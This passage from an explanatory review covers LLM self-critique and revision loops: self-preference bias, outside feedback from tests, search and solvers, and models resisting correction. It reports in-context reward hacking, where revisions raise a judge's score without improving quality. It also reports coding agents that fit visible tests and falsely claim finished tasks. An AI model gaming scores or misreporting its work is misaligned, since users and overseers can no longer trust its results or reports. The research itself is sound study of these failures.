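| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the study claimed a broader advantage. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the advantage came from the first of three runs, and after excluding one run of same-session reviews whose records could not be verified. Including that run would have made the new session's lead significant.

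The reviews also differed in language. The texts and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the new-session reviews were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the program that matched findings to planted errors may have given English reviews too little credit, so the net effect could have favored either group of reviews.

The planted errors may also have made the same-session reviews look better than they would be in practice. The model had not made those errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when a model rated text from another source. Reviewing in a fresh context takes little compute, since the reviewer reads perhaps 5,000 tokens instead of a production history of 50,000 or more. It is worth using as a default, but even the best review method found fewer than a third of the planted errors.

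It is less clear what the new context should include. A critic without the original request can find contradictions and factual errors, but it cannot tell whether the draft does what the user wanted. In Song's experiment, adding the request seemed to make reviews slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. For most loops it makes sense to include the request and leave out the earlier drafts, reasoning and praise.

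Using a different model as the critic prevents the judge from favouring its own text. Mahbub and Feng recommend this for evaluations. In the code test, however, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in a new conversation both scored 0.99 when judging GPT-5's patches, so a fresh context was enough there. A different model helps more if it has information the writer lacks. If it is weaker than the writer, or has the same false information, it may miss the error too.

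Disguising the author is mainly useful when a judge compares answers from several models. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, and people found no difference in quality. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose another model's correct answer more often. When the judge's own answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2, so both still chose the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

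A stronger disguise had the opposite effect. When the judge first paraphrased the rival answer into its own style, both self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased. With style no longer separating the answers, the judge apparently favored the one it agreed with. Hiding a familiar style therefore does not correct a judge's mistaken beliefs.

As a side effect, the synonyms raised accuracy for six of nine judges across all comparisons with one correct answer, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 points. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive style, which reduced the measured bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting is riskier in a refinement loop, where the critic has to judge the draft's exact wording.

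Asking the judge narrower questions can also help. Yang and colleagues asked biased judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Judging one criterion at a time leaves less opportunity for a familiar style to influence the whole verdict.

### Scores that rise without better work

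So far, each experiment has involved a single verdict. A loop repeats the verdict and acts on it, so a small leniency can build up. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, followed six models for up to ten rounds of translation, writing with required words, and mathematics. They defined bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the true score:

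bias = average of (own score − true score).

A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted one point and each major error subtracted five, down to a minimum of −25. A model that gives a translation −5 when a person would give it −15 has a bias of +10 on that example, equivalent to missing two major errors.

Each model translated 100 sentences from each of four languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, into English. An automatic comparison with reference translations replaced human scoring on the full set. To check the result, a graduate student scored 50 initial Yoruba translations and 50 from the tenth round for each of three models. The table shows the bias calculated from the student's scores.

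| Model | First draft | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

None of the three models produced measurably better translations by the end, although the scores they gave themselves had risen. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it started near the maximum of 25, so it had little room to grow.

One translation from Yoruba to English shows how this happens. In the original, a researcher says he now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, getting the number, the animal and the medical result wrong. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two revisions later, the sentence read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", and "he added" had become "he elaborated". The human score was still −11, but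 GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

The loop's acceptance rule guarantees part of this pattern. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the accepted draft's score could not fall. A rising score is therefore not evidence that quality improved. The loop is also more likely to keep a revision that the model overrates by chance.

Selection can inflate scores even without revision. In another experiment, models translated the same sentence several times and kept the version they rated highest. The bias of Llama 2 7B rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

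The translations scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding, even though they were no more accurate. Fluency helps if the meaning is already right, but a mistranslation that reads smoothly may be harder for a person to catch.

Style also seems to contribute. GPT-4 and Gemini were too harsh when they scored translations from a separate system. After they paraphrased those translations, the true quality fell, and their scores became more generous relative to it. This is the study's best evidence for self-preference. The main experiments did not compare each model's scores for its own work with its scores for other models' work, so much of the measured "self-bias" could be general leniency.

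The results varied with the task. On the required-words task, GPT-3.5 initially included every word in about 2% of its texts, and the loop raised this to about 20% by the fifth round. Progress then stalled, while the scores GPT-3.5 gave itself kept rising. GPT-4 started at about 40% and had trouble spotting the few words still missing. A biased judge can therefore help a loop fix obvious faults but later accept drafts with less obvious ones.

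GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two rounds when it received accurate feedback from a separate program, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. The program compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. This was oracle feedback because it relied on the reference, but the result suggests that GPT-4 knew enough Yoruba to fix the sentence and that its own scoring had kept it from doing so.

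Bias also varied with model size in Llama 2. It levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter version but kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Because these versions belong to the same family, comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of a trend within the Llama 2 family than of how much bias current systems have.

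### What the essay experiment adds

Pan, He and colleagues found the same divergence in an experiment with college essays, where one model was both judge and author. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores even though every edit replaced the previous version, whether or not it scored higher. With GPT-3.5, the human scores even fell in the last round.

The human scoring was reasonably careful. The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them scored each essay out of 10. No one saw more than one version of the same essay, so the raters could not reward a version for improving on another.

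A second judge helps to explain the inflation. It was the same model with the same instructions, but it saw one essay at a time and took no part in the editing. In this role, GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human scores, so it could grade these essays about as people did, and its scores drifted only when it took part in the loop.

This result is also evidence against style as the sole explanation for the higher scores. People wrote the original essays, and each round probably moved them closer to GPT-3.5's own style. If that style alone had raised the scores, the separate judge should have given higher scores too.

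The researchers suspected that the judge and author came to share a misreading of the criteria as their common history grew. That would explain why the gap was significant only when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds. The total amount of history cannot explain this pattern, because the unequal conditions contained more text than the condition where each role saw only one round. But each condition had only 23 essays, and a gap may still exist where the difference was not significant. The result with the separate judge is a stronger reason to withhold the history from the critic.

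GPT-4 also gave higher scores than humans did, but its scores and theirs did not move in opposite directions, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. This suggests a more capable model may be less prone to the problem. But a comparison of only two models cannot show whether size, training or something else made the difference.

### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task better. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where training can strengthen any behaviour that earns a high score, even if it exploits a flaw in the scoring. In-context reward hacking happens while a model is in use, with its weights fixed. Feedback in the context leads the model towards outputs that score higher but are no better, or are worse.

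Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a test for it. Let *S*ₜ be the score that guides the loop after round *t*, and *Q*ₜ the quality by an independent measure. The clearest sign is a round in which

*S*ₜ₊₁ > *S*ₜ and *Q*ₜ₊₁ < *Q*ₜ.

GPT-4's first revision of the sentence about the mice meets this condition. GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to −10 while the human score fell from −11 to −12. In the next round, GPT-4's score jumped to 0 and the human score returned to −11. Wahi also counts cases in which the score rises and quality stays the same, as happened over the two rounds combined.

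This definition doesn't require the model to intend to cheat or to know about the flaw. A reviser may happen to try a phrase that the judge overrates. If the loop keeps that phrase and builds on it, the effect is the same as if the model had exploited the judge on purpose.

An inflated score isn't always harmful. If a judge adds two points to every draft, it still ranks the drafts correctly, and a loop that returns the highest-scoring one will choose well. But a loop that stops at a fixed score would stop too early. Reward hacking can occur only when the judge overrates some drafts more than others and revision can produce more of the overrated kind.

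The same thing can happen when a loop revises a prompt instead of an answer. Wahi describes a deployed system that identified defects and wrote explanations that a judge model assessed. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A flaw in a saved prompt spreads further than one in a single answer because the prompt affects every later task. However, a person can read the prompt, compare it with the old version and restore the old one.

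Researchers use the term for several related problems. Pan, He and colleagues define it as a gap between the judge's score and human judgement under the same criteria. They contrast this with work on harmful side effects, in which a loop that revised tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic. Such a loop may achieve its stated aim while damaging something the score leaves out. *COBALT* (2026) applies the term to code revision with faulty tests, where a model may break a correct program to satisfy a wrong test. The flaw there is in the outside feedback, and the judge need not be the writer.

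A builder can check for in-context reward hacking by keeping one judge out of the loop. That judge should score the first and last drafts in separate conversations, without being told which is which. If the loop's score has risen and the separate score hasn't, the extra rounds have probably fitted the text to the loop's judge. The separate judge can be the same model, as in the essay experiment, but people should also score a sample, because a second copy may make the same mistakes. The builder should also keep the separate scores out of the prompts and the stopping rule, because they are no longer an independent check once the loop optimises them.

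## Feedback from outside: tests, tools and sources

A test result or a retrieved page can reveal an error that a model would miss when rereading its own draft. For example, the model may fail to find a bug in a program, but a test can show that the program returned 122 instead of the correct 118. The model still has to work out the cause, and often has to decide what to run or look up.

### From a failing test to a repair

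*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) describes a repair by OpenAI's o4-mini on LeetCode, a website with programming exercises and automatic tests. The program must make all the numbers in a list equal by raising them, at the lowest total cost. Raising one number by 1 has one cost, and raising two different numbers by 1 each has another.

The first draft passed 98.3% of the tests. It failed on the list 55, 52, 29 and 11, with a price of 18 for a single raise and 2 for a pair. The feedback contained this input, the expected output of 118 and the actual output of 122.

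Raising every number to 63 costs 122, because it takes 105 raises, or 52 pairs and one single (52 × 2 + 18). Raising every number to 62 takes 50 pairs and one single, which costs 118. The program tried only a few targets, and 62 was not among them.

The model added a lower target and passed that test, but the new version failed on 60, 19, 53, 31 and 57, where it returned 144 instead of 90. This time the best target was one higher than any the program had tried. The third version always tries five targets:

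`candidates = {base, base + 1, T0 - 1, T0, T0 + 1}`

Here `base` is the largest number in the list, and `T0` is roughly the point at which nearly all the raises can be done in pairs. This version passed every test. The feedback did not include the location of the fault, so the model had to infer the cause from one input and its correct output.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this loop in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. The model writes a program, the system runs it, and the model explains the code line by line or traces what it should do. The model then receives the explanation and test results with a request to fix the program. The loop allowed up to ten turns, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

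They also ran the loop without executing the tests, so the model had to judge the code by reading it. The table gives the percentage of correct programs with the best form of feedback in each condition.

| Task and model | First draft | Repair without running tests | Repair with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate C++ to Python, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Translate C++ to Python, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
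| Write Python from a description, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Write Python from a description, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 74.2 |

The translation results make the loop look better than it is. The same tests were used to trigger revisions and to score the final programs, so the loop could not break a correct program. In the other task, the model saw one test and the researchers kept two hidden for the final evaluation. Running the visible test added another four to five points there.

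Running code can help even when nobody knows the right output. In one demonstration, a database query has to list customers who have at least one order marked "On Road" and at least one marked "Shipped". The first query accepts customers with either status. The second requires a single order to have both statuses and returns an empty table, which strongly suggests a mistake. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps those who appear in both groups. But on a set of such database questions, repeatedly running and revising queries raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

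### Repairing a program or writing a new one

If tests can recognise a correct program, a system can also discard a failed program and write a new one instead of repairing it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches with the same compute budget.

Their system wrote *n* programs and ran them against the tests. For each program that failed, the model wrote an explanation and a repaired program, up to *m* times. This produced up to *n* + *nm* programs, and the baseline was the same number of programs written from scratch. Each method succeeded if at least one of its programs passed.

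On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, the benefit of repair for GPT-4 depended on how the system divided its budget between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each (20 programs) succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each (22 programs) succeeded only 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh ones. With more first drafts, at least one is more likely to be close to a correct solution, while ten repairs of a bad approach may all fail.

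GPT-3.5 gained little from repair on the same problems, except with large budgets, but on the hardest of them repair did up to 34% better than fresh samples. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when repair would win, because problems that are easy to repair are usually also easy to solve from scratch. Their main comparison counted programs and left out the explanations, but counting tokens instead gave the same general pattern.

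When a stronger model explained the failures instead of the weaker model itself, the weaker model's repairs beat both its own self-repair and fresh samples at every budget.

People gave GPT-4 the better explanations. Sixteen participants wrote explanations for 40 failed programs, two per program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. The table gives the share of repairs that passed the tests.

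| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The participants rarely supplied code, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying their answers. Its own explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants. The participants sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The failed test had already shown that each program was wrong, so the hard part was working out why. The study didn't record how long people took, so it can't show whether their help was worth the time.

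### Looking up what a draft claims

For factual writing, a search engine can take the place of the tests. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built a system that takes a finished text and returns a revised text with up to five supporting passages. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes questions that cover the claims in the draft.
2. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages and picks the most relevant passage of up to four sentences.
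3. A model compares the answer implied by the draft with the answer implied by the passage.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft to match the passage and changes as little else as possible.

In one example from the prompts, the draft says that during sleep the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The retrieved passage cites a small study that found an average of about two hours, so the edit changes 45 minutes to two hours. But the passage doesn't mention sleep, so the corrected sentence is still only partly supported.

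In long answers by Google's PaLM model, revision raised the share of sentences fully supported by the retrieved passages from 35.4% to 43.4%. The revisions kept the original intent in 90% of cases. Another editing system reached 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16%, often because it reduced the text to one sentence. Both measures are necessary because a system can raise support by deleting every claim it can't find evidence for.

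The wording of a search also matters, because a critic that searches for the draft's own words may find only sources that agree with it. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search for that sentence returned an article that repeated the claim, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

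Gao and colleagues stress that a supported claim isn't necessarily true. Their system changed a correct statement that a crime drama aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992, because it found a page advertising the show on MeTV, which broadcasts reruns. In another text, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left unchanged the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

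In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave the model more control over the search. The model critiques its answer, writes a query, reads a short extract from the top result and can search again before it revises. The researchers tested ChatGPT on 500 questions from each of three sets. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer.

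| Question set | First answer | Search before answering | Review without search | Review with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 69.8 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

Search accounted for most of the gain from review. The second column is relevant to Kamoi and colleagues' objection that a system could have searched before writing. Searching afterwards scored higher on all three datasets, but the method that searched first may have been a weak baseline, since it did worse on TriviaQA than no search at all. On HotpotQA, where searching first worked well, searching afterwards scored only 2.7 points higher.

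A tool adds less when its output doesn't show whether the answer is right. In the same study, ChatGPT wrote programs to solve grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when the model reviewed each program with its output, and to 77.0% when it reviewed the program alone. There were no tests, so the interpreter could return only an error message or a number, and a program that solved the wrong problem could also return a number.

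Gou and colleagues also used an automatic toxicity score as feedback on offensive text. Over 25 attempts at each prompt, the chance that ChatGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. But the same tool provided the feedback and measured the results, so it isn't clear that people would find the text less offensive.

### Saving lessons for the next attempt

Some tasks involve a long series of actions, and a mistake near the start can ruin everything after it. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model start such tasks again with written notes on what went wrong. The loop has three parts:

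- The actor receives the task and any saved notes, and produces a series of actions.
- The evaluator receives the record of those actions and returns a score or a verdict.
- The reflection model receives the record and the verdict, and writes a short note for the next attempt.

To save space, the system keeps only the last one to three notes.

In a simulated household, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and took the mug, but then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and repeatedly tried to use one. After failing, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

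The note's lesson about search order probably didn't matter, since the agent took the mug first again. The useful part was the lamp's location, which came from the environment.

With such notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A simple rule detected most failures, such as repeating an action or taking more than 30 steps. Each task used the same room on every attempt, so notes about where things were stayed true. In an online shopping test, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts, and its notes did not help. The gains on question answering depended on using an answer key to decide when to try again.

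*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adds the same design to an agent that controls household devices, again with at most three saved notes.

### Newer models with the same kinds of feedback

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested five more recent models on 1,000 problems, including logic puzzles, unusual Sudokus and planning tasks. The models translated each problem into answer set programming, a language for rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". A separate program, the solver, then searched for a solution that satisfied every rule.

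The solver returned a solution, an error message or a report that no solution existed. The model then either accepted the result or rewrote its program. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with about two revisions per problem. o4-mini gained the most, rising from 36.6% to 82.3%. The study didn't compare revision with writing the same number of fresh programs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

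The feedback worked much better for some errors than for others. The table counts the failures of four reasoning models on 300 puzzles.

| Fault in the program | Without revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| It contained a syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| It ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| It had no solution | 116 | 104 |
| It gave a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Nearly all the syntax errors disappeared, but the number of wrong solutions rose slightly. Some programs that had failed to run probably contained other mistakes, which became visible only after the repair. When a program has no solution, the solver's output doesn't show which rules conflict, so the model has little information to guide a correction.

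The solver also can't check whether the program matches the puzzle. The model made that judgement, and it was often wrong. Of the answers each model accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek-V3. On one set of reasoning problems, revision lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 97.5% to 93.8%.

Zhang and Kothari compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two models that don't reason at length, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model had up to ten attempts at 32 hard LeetCode problems in both Python and Java. They counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some. The table combines the results for both languages.

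| Error | Fixed by reasoning models | Fixed by the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Program did not compile | 10 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Program crashed | 24 of 30 | 4 of 16 |
| Wrong answer | 163 of 292 (56%) | 244 of 892 (27%) |
| Program too slow | 25 of 111 (23%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |

The reasoning models fixed wrong answers about twice as often. Part of that gap may come from how failures were counted, since a model that keeps failing a hard problem adds a new failure every round.

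Both groups had difficulty with slow programs. All ten of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at one problem exceeded the time limit, although nearly every version passed 99.56% of the tests. The feedback was to make the algorithm faster, but it did not identify the slow part.

All four models' success rates rose over the ten attempts, but the researchers had chosen these 32 problems because models had failed them most often. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of them at its first attempt. Some later success was therefore likely even without feedback, and the study did not compare the results with ten independent attempts made without feedback.

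### When a program passes the tests but fails the task

Tests cover only some of the possible inputs. The dog-grooming program described earlier should print 20 when given two dogs, 20 minutes a day and 30 days. If that is the only test, a program that always prints 20 will pass.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this problem in large programs. Coding agents receive a description of the software and a set of visible tests, each checking one feature. Hidden tests use the same features in combination, as a real user would. The measure is the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

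Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden ones. The gap between the two was wider for smaller models, and it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats this gap as reward hacking, though an agent that honestly tries to build the whole system could also make mistakes when features interact.

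*AgentSWE* (2026) found a similar failure when coding agents had to build other agents. The builders fitted their work to the visible test cases and delivered systems that looked complete but didn't work. They also claimed to have finished tasks when their own records showed they hadn't. A loop should therefore take results directly from the test program, not from the agent's report.

If no tests exist, a model can write its own, but its misunderstandings may end up in both the program and the tests. Shinn and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on two sets of Python problems. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP.

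The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. Among programs that passed the self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. GPT-4 already solved about 80% of the MBPP problems, so passing its own tests raised the chance that a program was correct to only about 84%. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct.

Even imperfect tests can be better than none. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with self-written tests and reflection. Tests alone left the score at 60%, while reflection alone lowered it to 52% because the model kept editing programs that were already right. Each eight-point difference represents only four problems.

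*SWE Atlas* (2026) checks model-written tests by running them on deliberately broken code, which good tests should reject. Stronger models wrote fewer tests, but these were more precise and caught more of the right failures, so more tests are not necessarily better. A builder can run the same check before relying on tests written by a model.

### Coding agents that run their own code

Modern coding agents can search a project, edit its files and run commands, so they routinely get feedback from running code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces their progress on the GitHub issues in SWE-bench. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them when given only retrieved code. A system that let a model work with files and commands solved about 12.5%, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70% of a human-checked subset. The models also improved greatly over that time, so these figures don't show how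 much of the gain came from the feedback loop.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on 500 issues and recorded when the agents wrote new test files.

| Model | Issues on which it wrote tests | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
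| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |

Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more issues. But the models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't settle whether tests help. The researchers therefore changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The cost changed substantially for three of the models.

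This doesn't mean that running code is useless, since the agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines without creating a test file. Many of the test files they did write contained more print commands than checks that could fail. The agents seem to have used these files mainly to see what the program was doing.

They also ran their new tests more often on the issues they failed to solve (6.45 times on average) than on those they solved (4.82), most likely because harder issues need more attempts. A long series of test runs in an agent's log is therefore not a sign that the patch is correct.

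There is less evidence from daily use than from benchmarks. *TDAD* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 code changes that agents submitted to projects on GitHub. The most common reasons for rejection included failed automated checks and regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. Some of these checks may run only after submission, too late for the agents to use the results. Where possible, teams should let agents run the same checks before submitting.

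### Which tasks have a reliable check?

Tasks differ in how much an outside check can settle.

| Task | Available check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make a program compile | The compiler | The program may do the wrong thing |
| Translate a program into another language | Running both versions on the same inputs | Differences on inputs that nobody tried |
| Fix a reported bug | Existing tests and a new test for the bug | Damage to behaviour that no test covers |
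| Solve a logic puzzle | A solver | A mistake in translating the puzzle |
| State a name, date or number | A reference source | The source may be wrong, outdated or about something else |
| Write an essay or give advice | The judgement of readers | Readers may disagree, and no program can settle the matter |

Outside feedback works unusually well for formal proofs, because a program can check every step. It also works well for translating code, since the original program can supply the right output for as many inputs as the builder wants to test.

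Factual claims vary more than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues found that retrieval worked best for distinct things such as a film, a person or a major event. It worked less well for general statements such as "Video games require electricity", because few web pages state anything so obvious. Failing to find support for such a statement is therefore weak evidence against it.

Most documents mix claims that a tool can check with claims it can't. In a report recommending a new bus route, a program can recalculate the costs and a search can confirm the population figures, but neither can show that the route is a good idea. A developer can have tools check the figures and a person review the recommendation. The loop should also record which parts no tool has checked, so that readers don't take correct arithmetic as support for the recommendation.

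## The revision step: acting on good feedback and resisting bad feedback

A failed test or a reader's comment improves a draft only if the reviser uses it well. The reviser can leave a fault in place despite accurate feedback, or spoil something correct in response to mistaken or empty feedback. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test of the second failure, so researchers need to measure both failures.

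### When accurate feedback fails

In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models near-ideal feedback. One model, the solver, answered a question. Another model received the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed, and explained the solver's mistake. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver could make up to ten attempts, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context.

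Accuracy rose substantially but levelled off below what such feedback should allow. The table covers the hardest questions for Llama 3.3 70B, which it answered correctly in at most about 10 of 100 samples.

| Task | Questions | Right at first | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% |
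| Many subjects (MMLU Pro) | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% |

Guided revision brought the best models on RefineBench close to a perfect score, but there the feedback could contain the answer.

Jiang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. In a sample, 96% of o4-mini's labels matched human ones. The label "resistance" means the feedback was sound but the solver failed to apply it.

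| Task | Version of Claude 3.7 | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Standard | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Standard | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

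The highest figures probably come from very few questions. AIME has only 30 problems, and 85.7% is what six out of seven would give.

Each GPQA question has four options, so a solver that avoided its earlier answers would reach the right one by its fourth attempt. A solver that was still wrong after ten attempts must have repeated a wrong answer or sometimes chosen no option at all. Lack of skill can't explain these failures, though it may explain why some solvers failed on other tasks despite trying to follow the feedback.

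In one example, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It treated the region as a rectangle with sides half as long and answered 1/4. According to the feedback, the boundary follows the perpendicular bisectors between the centre and the corners, which usually slope. Each bisector cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2. The model replied that its understanding had changed and repeated the point about sloping lines, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

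Solvers claimed to understand the feedback more than 95% of the time, so a builder should check the new draft and ignore such assurances.

Another published example is less convincing. Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Green Revolution, and the feedback was to look for an earlier crop, with no evidence that there was one. The model kept its answer, which matches the usual history. Some of the resistance to feedback that was measured may therefore come from vague feedback or doubtful answer keys.

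The researchers ruled out several possible causes. Resistance wasn't consistently linked to a topic's familiarity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Harder problems didn't produce more resistance either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The models also didn't all fail on the same questions. Three Llama models failed on 29 GPQA questions between them, but all three failed on only two of those.

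Confidence was a better predictor. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy

H = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ),

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group *i*. If all the samples agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. When H was near 0, feedback produced almost no improvement. At higher values, the net gain was 40% to 80% of the answers that had been wrong. But the model had already received the feedback when it produced these samples, so a low value may partly show that it was repeating itself. The probability it gave to its first answer, before any feedback, was a poor guide to how much it would improve.

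Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round hardly helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the solver had already tried worked better, though on multiple-choice questions some of that gain probably came from the process of elimination.

### What a user's comment adds

Users rarely have a worked solution, and many of their comments are brief. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured the value of such comments by having models revise the same faulty response with and without a comment.

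They took answers to 500 demanding prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant four kinds of errors in them. In one case, it removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote a user's comment at three levels of detail. The table shows how often the revision fixed the error.

| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
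|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. The paper's text gives 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with the full comment.

The researchers then used comments from 1,000 real conversations, which raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These figures are rough because the model that judged whether problems were resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators on this data.

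The smaller model gained more percentage points in both experiments, but it also had more errors left to fix. With the full comment, Gemini 3 Flash eliminated about 68% of the planted errors it would otherwise have left, and Qwen3-8B about 62%. In the real conversations, the figures were about 63% for Gemini and 36% for Qwen. A person using a small model therefore gains more by commenting, even though the larger model seems to make better use of each comment.

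The benefit can disappear if another model chooses between the drafts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem. As the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision in 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases with planted errors and in only 34% of its cases from real conversations. Otherwise, it chose the faulty revision or declared a tie. Style changes often influenced its choice, so a loop that keeps the draft with the best overall rating may discard the correction the user asked for. It is safer to ask the judge whether the draft fixes that particular fault. When the judge had the correct fix and only had to check for it, its judgments on the planted errors closely matched people's.

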